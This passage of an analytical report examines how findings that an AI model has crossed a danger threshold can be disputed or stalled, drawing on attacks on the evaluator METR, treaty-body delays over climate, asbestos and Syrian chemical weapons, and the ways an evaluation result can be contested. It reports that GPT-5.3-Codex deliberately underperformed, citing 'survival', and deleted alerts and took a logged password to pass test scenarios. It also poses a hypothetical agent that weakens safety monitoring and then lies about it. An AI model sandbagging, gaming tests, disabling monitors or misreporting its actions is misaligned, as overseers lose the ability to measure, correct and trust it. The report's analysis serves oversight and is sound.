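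These arguments need a different response from objections to the evidence. The panel can answer a complaint about leaked test projects by running new ones, but no evaluation can settle whether a halt is worth delaying medicines. If the panel tries to answer that question, it goes beyond its expertise and gives critics a better reason to call it political. The member states have to answer it, ideally when they write the charter.

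The state of Michigan alleges in a January 2026 complaint, quoted by Kuh, that oil companies moved from denial to subtler messages because of opinion polls and damage to their reputations, not because the science had changed. No court has yet ruled on that claim. If it is right, a company may stop disputing a finding without accepting its implications.

### The attacks on METR in September 2026

The nearest parallel in AI concerns METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. In September 2026, METR had recently investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei had just proposed it as an example of the outside evaluators who should work inside AI companies. Critics soon questioned whether METR was trustworthy.

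Some of the complaints concerned personal ties. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. Critics also objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. METR has said it takes no money from frontier AI companies. Its spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

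Bass (2026) argued in a post on X that the evaluator METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He said that a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was the main source of money for the groups that fund METR, and that the foundation held Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier.

A donor with billions of dollars in Anthropic gives METR a conflict of interest that readers should know about, but this is very different from Anthropic paying METR. A halt would hurt Anthropic's shares, so dependence on them should tempt METR to play down the danger of Anthropic's models. If METR reported that one of those models had crossed a threshold, its funding would therefore make the finding more believable. Bass avoids this conclusion by arguing that alarm also benefits Anthropic, because it makes the models sound powerful and invites rules that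 favour the company. On his theory, reassuring and alarming reports both help Anthropic, so nothing it published could count in METR's favour.

Other attacks had even less to do with METR's work. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, a view that has no bearing on whether METR measures AI systems correctly.

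Some critics had better arguments. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

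In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raised similar doubts about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traced the staff and board members the organizations share with one another, with AI companies, and with charities linked to effective altruism. He is hard to dismiss as an ally of the industry, since he studies how technology companies distort research and has written on the subject with Cailin O'Connor, who helped build the propagandist model described earlier.

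These two criticisms suggest remedies, such as more staff, rules on conflicts of interest and access that a company cannot revoke, whereas an objection to the chief executive's politics suggests none except ignoring METR. The two criticisms would also apply equally if METR had reported that every model was safe.

### Who was behind the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a report for the publication Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading such criticism. He used AI tools to help run keyword searches, which collected over 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety groups. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, one of which was criticism of METR. Posts in all nine spiked just after 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew 173 million views.

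Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping set of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political allies. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A donation to such a group does not show that the donor was involved in anyone's posts.

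Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who regard fears about AI as hype. Because he searched for accounts that pushed this message, his collection cannot show what share of all criticism came from people connected with the industry. Measuring that would require a random sample of critical posts and a check on how accurately the AI tools had sorted them.

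The spike in early September is consistent with a coordinated campaign, but also with many people reacting to the same news. On the other side, *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer looked at which accounts had shared Coxon's warning in its first minutes. Thayer found that they belonged to people in overlapping funding networks and inferred a well-funded publicity operation. Both men treated like-minded accounts posting at the same time as a sign of organization, but proving it would require evidence of instructions or payments, like the evidence the tobacco lawsuits produced.

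Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct. He concedes that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism. According to Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, his earlier work found that Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

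For *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*, Transformer had also asked Innovation Council Action about the apparent demise of a related campaign fund. A spokesperson said that reports of the group's spending remained accurate and called the story "lame". Both replies concern earlier stories, so neither rebuts the findings about September. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, has made the opposite accusation. According to *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, he told the *New York Post* that there was a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" with no regard for the consequences.

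Despite the attacks on METR, Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several evaluators makes it harder to discredit a finding by discrediting one of them, provided they do not all depend on the same donors or the same company's goodwill.

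### Counting corporate influence in news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, suggests how difficult it is to measure such tactics. It lists 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their own interests, from lobbying and bribery to playing down risks, and reports 249 examples from 100 news articles.

Researchers had shared the first 25 articles in a private discussion forum, as part of a larger collection about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. The forum articles averaged 3.2 examples each and the Reuters stories 2.3. The gap was far wider for some tactics, such as lobbying, which appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The total of 249 examples therefore depends heavily on how many articles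 came from each source.

Two members of the team read each article separately. They picked exactly the same tactics in 21 articles, agreed on some but not all in 44, and had no tactic in common in the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped the examples they could not agree on. This made the final selection more careful, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same definitions could get a quite different number.

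Birhane and colleagues say that the study is descriptive and cannot show whether any of these tactics changed a law. It also counts only what journalists reported, so it would miss a successful private meeting that no reporter heard about. The coding cannot separate sincere doubt from manufactured doubt. For example, one of the 27 tactics, "undermining risks", covers minimising potential harms, and a reader must already have a view of how large the risk is to apply that label.

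## How governments stall findings from inside a treaty body

A government that belongs to a treaty body can often stop an official finding itself, while a company has to persuade someone else to stop it. The government votes on the finding, or withholds its consent where the rules require everyone's. It helps write the mandate, so it can keep an awkward question out of the inquiry. It also approves the budget and, if the evidence is on its territory, decides whether inspectors may enter.

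Governments have used these powers against findings on climate change, asbestos and chemical weapons. The delays have lasted from a few days to almost two decades, depending more on the decision rule than on the quality of the objection.

### One adjective in Madrid

Governments approve each IPCC summary line by line. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". The 1995 meeting in Madrid shows that a determined minority can use this process to win concessions.

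The draft summary at Madrid referred to an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected that the evidence was too preliminary to support that word. Oreskes and Conway recount that delegates tried nearly thirty alternatives before the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible".

The objectors had a case, because the studies that claimed to detect a human influence were new. "Appreciable" also suggests a large influence, whereas "discernible" means only that scientists can detect one. "Discernible" was closer to what Santer's chapter had shown. The argument took up much of a three-day meeting but did not delay the report.

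A government at the IPCC gains little by holding out over a sentence in a report's summary. The authors are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. If a government still disagrees, the IPCC's procedures allow its view to be recorded while the summary is approved.

### Six failures to agree on a date

A government may do better by keeping a report from coming out in time. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, and its members have failed at six meetings to agree when to publish the three main reports, which cover climate science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, no earlier assessment took more than 23 months to get a timetable. By December 2026, the seventh had gone 41 months without a timetable.

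The dispute is about the *global stocktake*, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement held every five years. The next one ends at a summit in November 2028, and dozens of countries, including many small island states, want all three IPCC reports finished by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for more time. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) adds China to that group.

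These countries don't dispute the science at these meetings. They say that governments and experts in poorer countries need more time to review the drafts, and that researchers there need more time to publish work the reports can cite. Saudi Arabia also argues that the IPCC's job is broader than supplying the stocktake. Luxembourg replied that the 2028 timetable was not rushed compared with the fifth assessment, but the dates in the table don't support that. The table uses Carbon Brief's record of past assessments and the four options from the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa that Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

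| Assessment | Time from the start of the cycle to the report on cutting emissions |
|---|---|
| Fourth | 5 years 1 month |
| Fifth | 6 years |
| Sixth, during the pandemic | 6 years 6 months |
| Seventh, fastest option | 5 years 2 months |
| Seventh, slowest option | 6 years |

The slowest option would take as long as the fifth assessment, and the fastest would take ten months less. Saint Kitts and Nevis made a better argument for the fast timetable when it noted that scientists have fewer special reports to write this time than during the sixth assessment.

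A short delay could have a large effect. Under one of the four options, the report on cutting emissions would appear in February 2029, three months too late for the stocktake, and the next stocktake is not due to finish until 2033. Governments could still use the report elsewhere, and they can bring other scientific evidence to the 2028 summit. But that evidence would lack the IPCC's standing, which the IPCC has partly because every government has approved its summaries.

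France has accused unnamed countries of trying to "arbitrarily slow down" publication. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments about inclusion are legitimate. A country can obstruct the process and raise a legitimate concern about inclusion, even in the same speech.

The dispute then spread to the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting explains that some countries objected to spending proposals for favouring one timetable. Without an agreed budget, the IPCC's secretariat cannot spend even the money it already has. On 4 December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They put off the decision on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March.

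That meeting also gave some support to countries' requests for more time. It took place online, and more than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten of them managed to participate.

The IPCC has responded mainly by continuing its work. Its members approve one year's activities at a time, authors are still writing, and Skea said in the spring that the science "has not been held up". But he also said the reports could appear in time for the stocktake only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. The countries that wanted a later date may therefore get it without winning an argument or a vote. The IPCC's principles allow votes on procedural questions, but governments have kept to consensus.

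### Ten conferences on white asbestos

Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, exporters need the importing country's informed consent before shipping a listed substance. Listing does not ban a substance, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN talks. A committee of 31 experts chosen by governments checks whether a substance meets the treaty's criteria. A conference of all the members then decides whether to list it, and a single member can block the listing.

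The committee found that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria. When the recommendation reached the conference in October 2006, Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru objected. Members have considered listing chrysotile at every conference since and have never agreed to do so. In Geneva in 2025 they failed to agree for the tenth time in 19 years, and the next conference is due in 2027.

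The objectors have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* lists the objectors at a later conference as Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria. Canada had been a major exporter, but it dropped its opposition in 2012 and later banned asbestos at home. This did not change the outcome because other countries still objected.

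This is a general problem with consensus in a large body. If each of n members has an independent probability p of objecting, the chance that at least one will block a decision is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The Rotterdam Convention has about 165 members. If each independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a listing, at least one would block it 81% of the time. The true figure is lower because allies tend to object together. But supporters still have to win over every member, since a single objection can block the listing.

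The objectors argue that chrysotile is less dangerous than other kinds of asbestos and that workers can handle it safely, especially once it is bound into cement. There is evidence that some other kinds are more likely to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. But the World Health Organization holds that chrysotile also causes cancer, and the treaty's criteria do not depend on whether a substance is the most dangerous of its kind.

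They also have an economic argument. Builders in poorer countries use chrysotile cement for cheap roofs and pipes, and in 2005 the trade was worth about $600 million a year. Exporters fear that listing would scare off buyers even though it bans nothing. They may be right, which gives them a reason to dislike the listing, but it doesn't show that the experts applied the criteria wrongly. A government with mines to protect still disputes the science because that is easier than arguing that buyers should have less information.

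Other substances besides chrysotile have been held up in this way. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) shows that members accepted two of the ten recommendations before the 2025 conference, those for the pesticide carbosulfan and certain formulations of another pesticide, fenthion. They could not agree on others, including mercury and the weedkiller paraquat. In 2017 some members proposed letting a 75% vote list a substance, but governments that supported the asbestos trade blocked that too, according to Hazards, a workers' safety magazine that campaigns against asbestos.

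### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013. From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. Its mandate let it establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible, with a one-year mandate that the Council later extended for another year. Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, could veto any further extension as one of the Council's five permanent members.

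On 4 April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint team blamed the Syrian government in a report on 26 October. Russia replied that the investigators had never visited the town. It also challenged the *chain of custody*, the record of who held each sample from collection to analysis, because many samples had come through people linked to the opposition.

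These were real weaknesses. The fact-finding mission had acknowledged that it could not verify the full chain of custody, and the investigators had stayed away because they judged the town too dangerous. The joint team also noted that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as arriving before the attack. It had not investigated these records and could not tell whether they pointed to a staged event or to poor record-keeping in the chaos. After the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003, governments had good reason to ask for strong evidence.

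But the finding did not depend only on the opposition's samples, so tampering with them would not have explained all the evidence. OPCW staff had attended autopsies of victims in Turkey. The Syrian government had handed over its own samples, which also contained sarin. Chemical traces in samples from the town also matched material from Syria's official stockpile.

Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate three times. It cast the first veto on 24 October, two days before the report came out, and said the Council should read the report before deciding. It cast the second on 16 November. The next day, it vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate for only 30 days while members negotiated, arguing there was no point in prolonging a flawed investigation without correcting it. Russia had supported a rival text that would have extended the mandate and sent the investigators to Khan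 Shaykhun, but too few members voted for it.

An honest critic could well have asked for that visit. The third veto is much harder to defend, because Russia had almost nothing to lose from 30 more days if it wanted a better investigation. The veto also stopped the team from investigating any later attack.

On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The OPCW's inspectors did not reach the site until 21 April. Syrian and Russian officials blamed the delay on security, and a UN security team had come under fire there, but the delay also left two weeks in which somebody could have tampered with the evidence. A state that controls a site can delay a visit and later criticize the inspectors for arriving late.

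Western governments moved the question to a body where Russia had no veto. Britain called a special conference of the OPCW's members, which voted on 27 June 2018 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, well over the two-thirds majority required. Russia made a serious legal argument that the treaty gave the OPCW no such power, that assigning blame was a matter for the Security Council, and that the vote in effect amended the treaty without following its amendment procedure. Supporters answered that the treaty already made the conference responsible for promoting compliance.

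Russia then voted against the budgets that paid for the new team, but the other members outvoted it. The team published its first report in April 2020, nearly 29 months after the joint team's mandate ran out, and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Some of that time went on recruiting staff and investigating, which would have taken months anyway. In 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. The team did not publish its finding on Douma, which also blamed the Syrian air force, until January 2023, more than four years and nine months after the attack.

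By then, Russia had more to cite than its own suspicions. In 2019 somebody leaked an assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, who thought two gas cylinders in Douma were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW's leaders said that later expert analysis did not support him. Russia cited the leak repeatedly. That doesn't make Henderson insincere, but it shows how useful a genuine disagreement among inspectors can be to a government that wants to discredit all of them.

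### Can governments alter the UN AI panel's reports?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Governments cannot change what the panel writes. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Its 40 members serve as individuals. In the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), they state that they had full discretion over the content. They describe the report as a broad consensus and do not expect any member to endorse every point.

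The UN's AI panel was a deliberate break with the IPCC. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains that the panel has no assembly of governments above it to set its rules or approve its text. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative link to the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Because governments could not agree on detailed rules, they let the panel write its own.

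It is less clear how the members settle disagreements among themselves. Tucker and colleagues complain that the preliminary report does not explain what counts as consensus or what happens to minority views. If one member could block a sentence, a government might try to get what it wanted through a sympathetic expert. The losing side in a simple majority vote might reasonably want its objection in print.

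Governments keep other powers over the panel, most of which are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

- **Appointments.** The Assembly appoints the members for three years from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, who must consider governments' nominations. It appointed the first 40 in February 2026 despite strong opposition from the United States, as reported by Desmarais (2026), in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*.
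- **Money.** The panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Tucker and colleagues list its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and note that the panel has not published the amounts or conditions.
- **Scope.** The panel may not deal with military AI.
- **Survival.** The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in its 2027–28 session.

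Some experts wanted governments to have more control. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2024) argued that involving member states deeply, as the IPCC does, would give the conclusions political legitimacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the report's language, with a two-thirds majority for each change. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it later. But this process takes time. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, while the AI panel must report every year.

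The panel reviews existing research and has no regulatory powers. Its independence has caused governments few problems so far because its conclusions don't oblige them to act. If a finding could stop a project worth billions of dollars, governments would probably fight much harder over who sits on the panel.

### Which members would object to a crossing finding

The joint laboratory's panel would have that power. Suppose it replaces the eight leaked projects and the model completes six of the new ones. With the 15 it had already completed, that makes 21 of 40, or 52.5%. The panel again reports that the model has crossed the threshold, and the finding goes to the council of the twelve member states.

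The members' interests differ, so they would object at different points. The table lists four invented members and the power each would most likely use.

| Member | Where it would intervene | Its argument | What is fair in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that relies on the laboratory for advanced AI | The council's decision on the finding | Its few AI specialists need more time to check the new projects | Richer members can check them much faster |
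| One with a strong AI industry of its own | The panel's mandate | The panel may report scores, but only governments may declare a crossing | Scientists should not decide political questions |
| The host country | Access to the building and the model | Foreign assessors need security clearance before they handle the model | A stolen model could be dangerous |
| The largest funder | The budget | The members never approved money for a second round of tests | Members should control spending |

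The member with its own AI industry may object for fear that other governments would later ask it to apply the same threshold to its companies, even though those companies could gain customers while the laboratory is idle. Like Russia at the OPCW, it could avoid arguing about the evidence by saying that the assessor had no authority to draw the conclusion.

None of the four has to claim that the model is safe. All four could be sincere, and the combined delay would be much the same. Suppose the new tests take three weeks, security clearances take four, and the council postpones its decision once, to its next quarterly meeting 13 weeks later. The total delay is 20 weeks. If training continued and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the laboratory's newest model would have a time horizon about 2.4 times as long by the time the council met.

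Each deferral causes a much longer delay in bodies that meet less often. The Rotterdam conference meets about every two years, and at the same pace AI time horizons would grow roughly a hundredfold between meetings. A council that ruled on AI systems at that interval would always be discussing models that were no longer in use.

If the council had to accept the finding by consensus, and each of the twelve members independently had a 10% chance of objecting, the chance of a block would be 72%. The founders could instead let the panel's finding take effect without the council's approval, much as the UN's AI panel publishes without needing governments' approval. Members that expected a halt to hurt them could still weaken the panel when the council appoints it, writes its mandate and sets its budget, but they would have to do so before they knew which model it would find dangerous.

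## What can be disputed in an AI evaluation result

The joint laboratory's panel found that the model had completed 21 of 40 research projects, against the charter's threshold of 20. A critic who got two of those successes disqualified would reverse the finding. The table lists seven parts of the result that a critic could fairly question. Its times are rough estimates for a well-staffed panel with full access to the model, and 13 weeks is the longest wait for a council meeting.

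| Part of the result | Honest objection | How it could gain time | What would settle it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | They are tidier than real research | Demand a new set before anyone acts | New projects, chosen by people with no stake | 12 weeks |
| Tools and attempts | The model had more tries than the charter intended | Ask for one new setting after another | Runs under every disputed setting, all reported | 1 week |
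| Leaked answers | The model had seen some solutions | Use one leak to reopen the whole method | Replacement projects | 3 weeks |
| Scoring | The markers passed flawed work | Recheck only the successes | Blind re-marking of all 40 | 2 weeks |
| Human comparison | A good researcher needs two weeks for these projects, not a month | Insist on a much larger group | More researchers doing the same projects | 10 weeks |
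| Wording of the threshold | "Without human help" is unclear | Refer the question to lawyers | A ruling by whoever may interpret the charter | 1 day to 13 weeks |
| Inference to danger | Passing a test is not the same as doing harm | Ask for proof of real harm | No test can settle it fully, so the members must decide | Up to 13 weeks |

A member state that raised these objections one at a time, saving the last two for the same council meeting, could use up 41 weeks. If it had to raise them all at once, the panel and the council could deal with them in about 13 weeks, or 22 if the objection to the projects themselves succeeded, because researchers would then have to do the new projects too.

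### Projects, tools and attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how many such choices go into a real result. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. OpenAI relied on three tests, which used hacking contests where the model must break into a system to find hidden text, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on simulated networks.

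OpenAI listed weaknesses in all three tests. The contests follow scripted paths, the web test leaves out other kinds of software, and the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. Because of technical problems, OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 web challenges. Anyone could use that list to demand better tests. Better tests would be welcome, but they take months to build, and existing ones become too easy for newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed new ones as models improved.

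The number of attempts can matter as much as the tasks. On the simulated networks, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. If its chance of success on each trial is p, its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^16

A model that fails 95% of its individual attempts would still pass 56% of the time when allowed several attempts. For the web flaws, OpenAI instead measured how often a single attempt succeeded, to learn how consistent the model was. Both choices make sense, because an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, while one whose failures set off alarms needs to be reliable.

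The joint laboratory's charter doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each project, or how many must succeed. Suppose the model gets two more attempts at each of the 40 projects, with a 90% chance of repeating each of its 21 successes and a 10% chance of completing each project it failed. If one success in three attempts is enough, it completes about 25 projects. If all three must succeed, it completes about 17. The panel could run both versions within days, but the results wouldn't show which one the founders meant.

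A low score can also mean that the model did not try. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model cannot look safe just by declining to answer. Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did worse on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding deployment restrictions.

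### Shortcuts and marking errors

A model can get a score it has not earned if the answers have leaked or the test has a loophole. In one of OpenAI's network scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, deleted the alerts and then took the hidden text. In another, it was supposed to find a flaw in the encryption but got the password from a logging service instead.

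OpenAI closed both holes and ran the scenarios again. The model found the encryption flaw as intended, but it never got past the alarms. The objection was therefore right only about the alarm result, which OpenAI could not have known without rerunning the scenarios. The shortcuts were arguably also evidence of hacking ability, much as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The marking can also be wrong. Suppose a model attempts 50 unpublished physics calculations, and the markers fail every answer that differs from the human solution. Some of those answers may be right, because the human solutions can contain errors. If each calculation takes an expert about a day, ten physicists could re-solve the whole set in about a week, which is quick for a scientific dispute but probably far slower than the model.

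Rechecking only some of the projects can distort the score, because rechecking only successes can only lower it or leave it unchanged, while rechecking only failures has the opposite effect. Suppose the joint laboratory's markers get each project wrong 5% of the time, in either direction. If a critic persuades the panel to recheck only the 21 successes, there is a 28% chance that at least two will be re-marked as failures, which would reverse the finding. If the panel rechecks all 40 projects, the chance of a reversal is about 14%.

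Some errors in an evaluation report don't affect its main result. The GPT-5.3-Codex card gives an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, a pass rate of 47% on the network scenarios, or 7 out of 15. But the card shows no result for that model on four of the scenarios, and it passed 64% of the other 11. The card's text also credits one success to a different model than the results table does. A critic could use both errors to make the card look careless. Neither affects the result for GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed 12 of 15, and OpenAI could correct them in an hour.

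### Which people to compare the model with

OpenAI compared its models with human experts on several biology tests, but not always in the same way. On one test, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%, and every model scored below both. On another, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With only 12 people, replacing one person near the top of the group could move that threshold by several points, so asking for a larger group is reasonable. For month-long projects, though, testing a larger group takes at least a month after the participants have been recruited.

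Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy, so it asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five people initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

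METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey, just as re-marking only the successes can bias a test score. METR concluded that the survey evidence was inadequate, yet it agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests and months of public use also suggested this. A critic who quoted only METR's view of the survey would mislead readers about the risk.

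The review took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April 2026, and by the end it already needed a note that it did not apply to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### The missing condition in OpenAI's framework

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute over the wording of a threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Midas Project, the watchdog where Johnston works, complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity ability, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

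OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, and in the system card it pointed out the ambiguity itself. But it did so on release, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. The new reading also makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI can't measure well. It admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this capability and had relied on substitutes.

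OpenAI applied opposite standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it took a lack of evidence as enough to treat the model as lacking autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

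The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project complained again, this time that OpenAI had released newer models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California sued OpenAI in November, but over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed sentence in an afternoon before the release. Ten months later, there still seems to have been no public ruling on what the framework required in February, so whether OpenAI broke the law remained unsettled.

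People can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when it is clearly worded. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI abilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the speed-up be plausibly due to AI. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already met it.

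METR had just estimated that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The threshold of two falls inside that interval, so the estimate is consistent with both Cotra's reading and Anthropic's. The baseline can also be disputed, because if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, METR compared the present with a period that was too fast, and the true multiple is higher.

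More months of data would narrow the interval. But the policy requires only an expectation, so anyone who insisted on waiting until the whole interval lay above two would be asking for much more than that.

### From a score to a danger

Even if everyone accepts the score and the wording, the model may not be dangerous. OpenAI itself wrote that doing well on all three cybersecurity tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Critics could also cite results from Irregular, an outside security firm. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of realistic multi-stage attacks. It averaged 72% on finding and exploiting software flaws, slightly below two earlier models that OpenAI had not rated High.

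OpenAI applied the cybersecurity safeguards before it understood these results, so the open scientific question did not delay them. Someone who wanted to avoid the safeguards could have asked OpenAI to wait for an answer.

Behaviour can be harder to interpret than a score. Suppose an agent at the joint laboratory treats a routine instruction as permission to weaken the safety monitoring, then falsely denies having done so. The developers might argue that the agent was only trying too hard to finish its task.

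The benign reading is plausible, because an agent that treats removing every obstacle as part of the job might switch off a monitor without any wish to escape oversight. The false denial fits this reading less well, although agents can also misreport their work by mistake. The panel could run copies of the agent through many versions of the same task, some with an explicit order to leave the monitoring alone. The benign reading would gain support if the copies obeyed that order, and would be hard to defend if they disobeyed it and hid what they had done.

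Such tests might take days, but an argument about what an agent was trying to do could go on indefinitely. A halt rule would be easier to apply if it covered weakening the monitoring for any reason. The panel would still have to decide whether the agent had permission, which a loosely worded instruction can leave unclear.

### Perplexity as a limit

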